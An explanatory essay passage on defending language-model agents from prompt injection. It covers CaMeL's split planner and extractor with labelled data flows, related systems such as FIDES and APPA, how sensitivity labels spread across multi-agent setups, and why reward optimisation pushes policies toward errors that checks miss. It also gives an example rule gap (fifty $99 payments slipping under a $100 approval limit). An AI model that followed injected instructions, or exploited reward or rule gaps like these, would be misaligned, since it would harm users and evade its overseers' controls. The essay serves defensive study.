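Language-model agents read emails and web pages, send messages and change files. The text they read may contain instructions from someone other than the user, which is called prompt injection. Telling the model what it may do does not reliably stop it from using forbidden tools. In *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), three models chose forbidden tools in 48.5% to 68.5% of tests without a filter, and the best prompt still left up to 37% of adversarial attempts unblocked. A filter outside the model prevents such calls whichever model is in use, provided that its records of users and tools are correct.

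CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, goes further by also controlling where data can go. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. One language model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program for the task.
2. A second model, which cannot use tools, extracts information from untrusted text.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and permitted readers.
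4. Before each use of a tool, ordinary code checks these labels and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in some messages and write to him. The messages can affect which address the second model returns, but they cannot add a step to the program. A policy can block sending anything to an address from an untrusted source. The design does not guarantee that the address is correct, and a strict policy would block the message even if it is.

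*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a standard test, with comparable task performance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that Microsoft's FIDES, which also tracks labels, was modestly less useful on the same test. A successor, *APPA* (2026), tries to recover rather than abandon the task when a rule blocks a step. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected trials, and usefulness was between 64.2% and 91%.

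Labels tend to spread, which is a large part of their drawback. If an agent with a memory makes 20 tool calls and one of them, at a random position, returns sensitive data, that call and every later one carry the sensitive label, an average of 10.5 calls, or just over half. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated the problem for groups of agents. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, sending everything through a central agent raised the share of labelled calls by about 5 percentage points compared with letting agents communicate directly.

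Spreading the work over more agents reduced the share of labelled calls, but linking every pair takes 10 connections for five agents and 190 for twenty, all of which need monitoring. No arrangement completely stopped labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove them. Their simulation counted labelled calls rather than failed tasks, so it doesn't show how much useful work the rules would block. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports from field tests that overly narrow rules can lead developers to switch off the protection entirely.

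CaMeL's policies also check each call separately, so they cannot naturally express a requirement such as "every open ticket must eventually be closed". Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole program before it runs and return any violation to the planning model for repair. Because their check simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

### What carries over from physical systems

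Built-in limits carry over best to permissions. "Only the finance team may read this file" has an exact meaning, and code can enforce it for every request, including one unlike anything in a model's training data. Permissions are in one respect easier to build in than physical laws, because the designer chooses the rule instead of having to discover it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) contrasts these policies with fuzzy ones, such as avoiding flattery, which developers can enforce only statistically.

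The hybrid approach carries over less well. The pendulum's equation gave the right force at angles absent from the network's training data. No known equation gives how valuable an answer is to a person, so nothing comparable keeps a reward accurate outside its training range. A checker comes closest, but it works only for tasks where someone can define a correct result, and it may cover only part of what people want.

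Optimisation makes such gaps more serious. The convection network could obey the conservation laws and still be badly wrong, but the atmosphere wasn't being optimised to exploit its errors. Training against a reward pushes a policy towards errors that the checks don't catch. The argument for bounded rewards is that they weaken this push, which they can do even if the bound doesn't accurately reflect quality.

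Exact rules have gaps as well. A developer who wants an agent to be careful with money might require approval for any payment above $100. Code can enforce this rule perfectly, but the rule would still allow fifty payments of $99. A limit on the total would close that gap, but it would not show whether any of the payments was a good idea.
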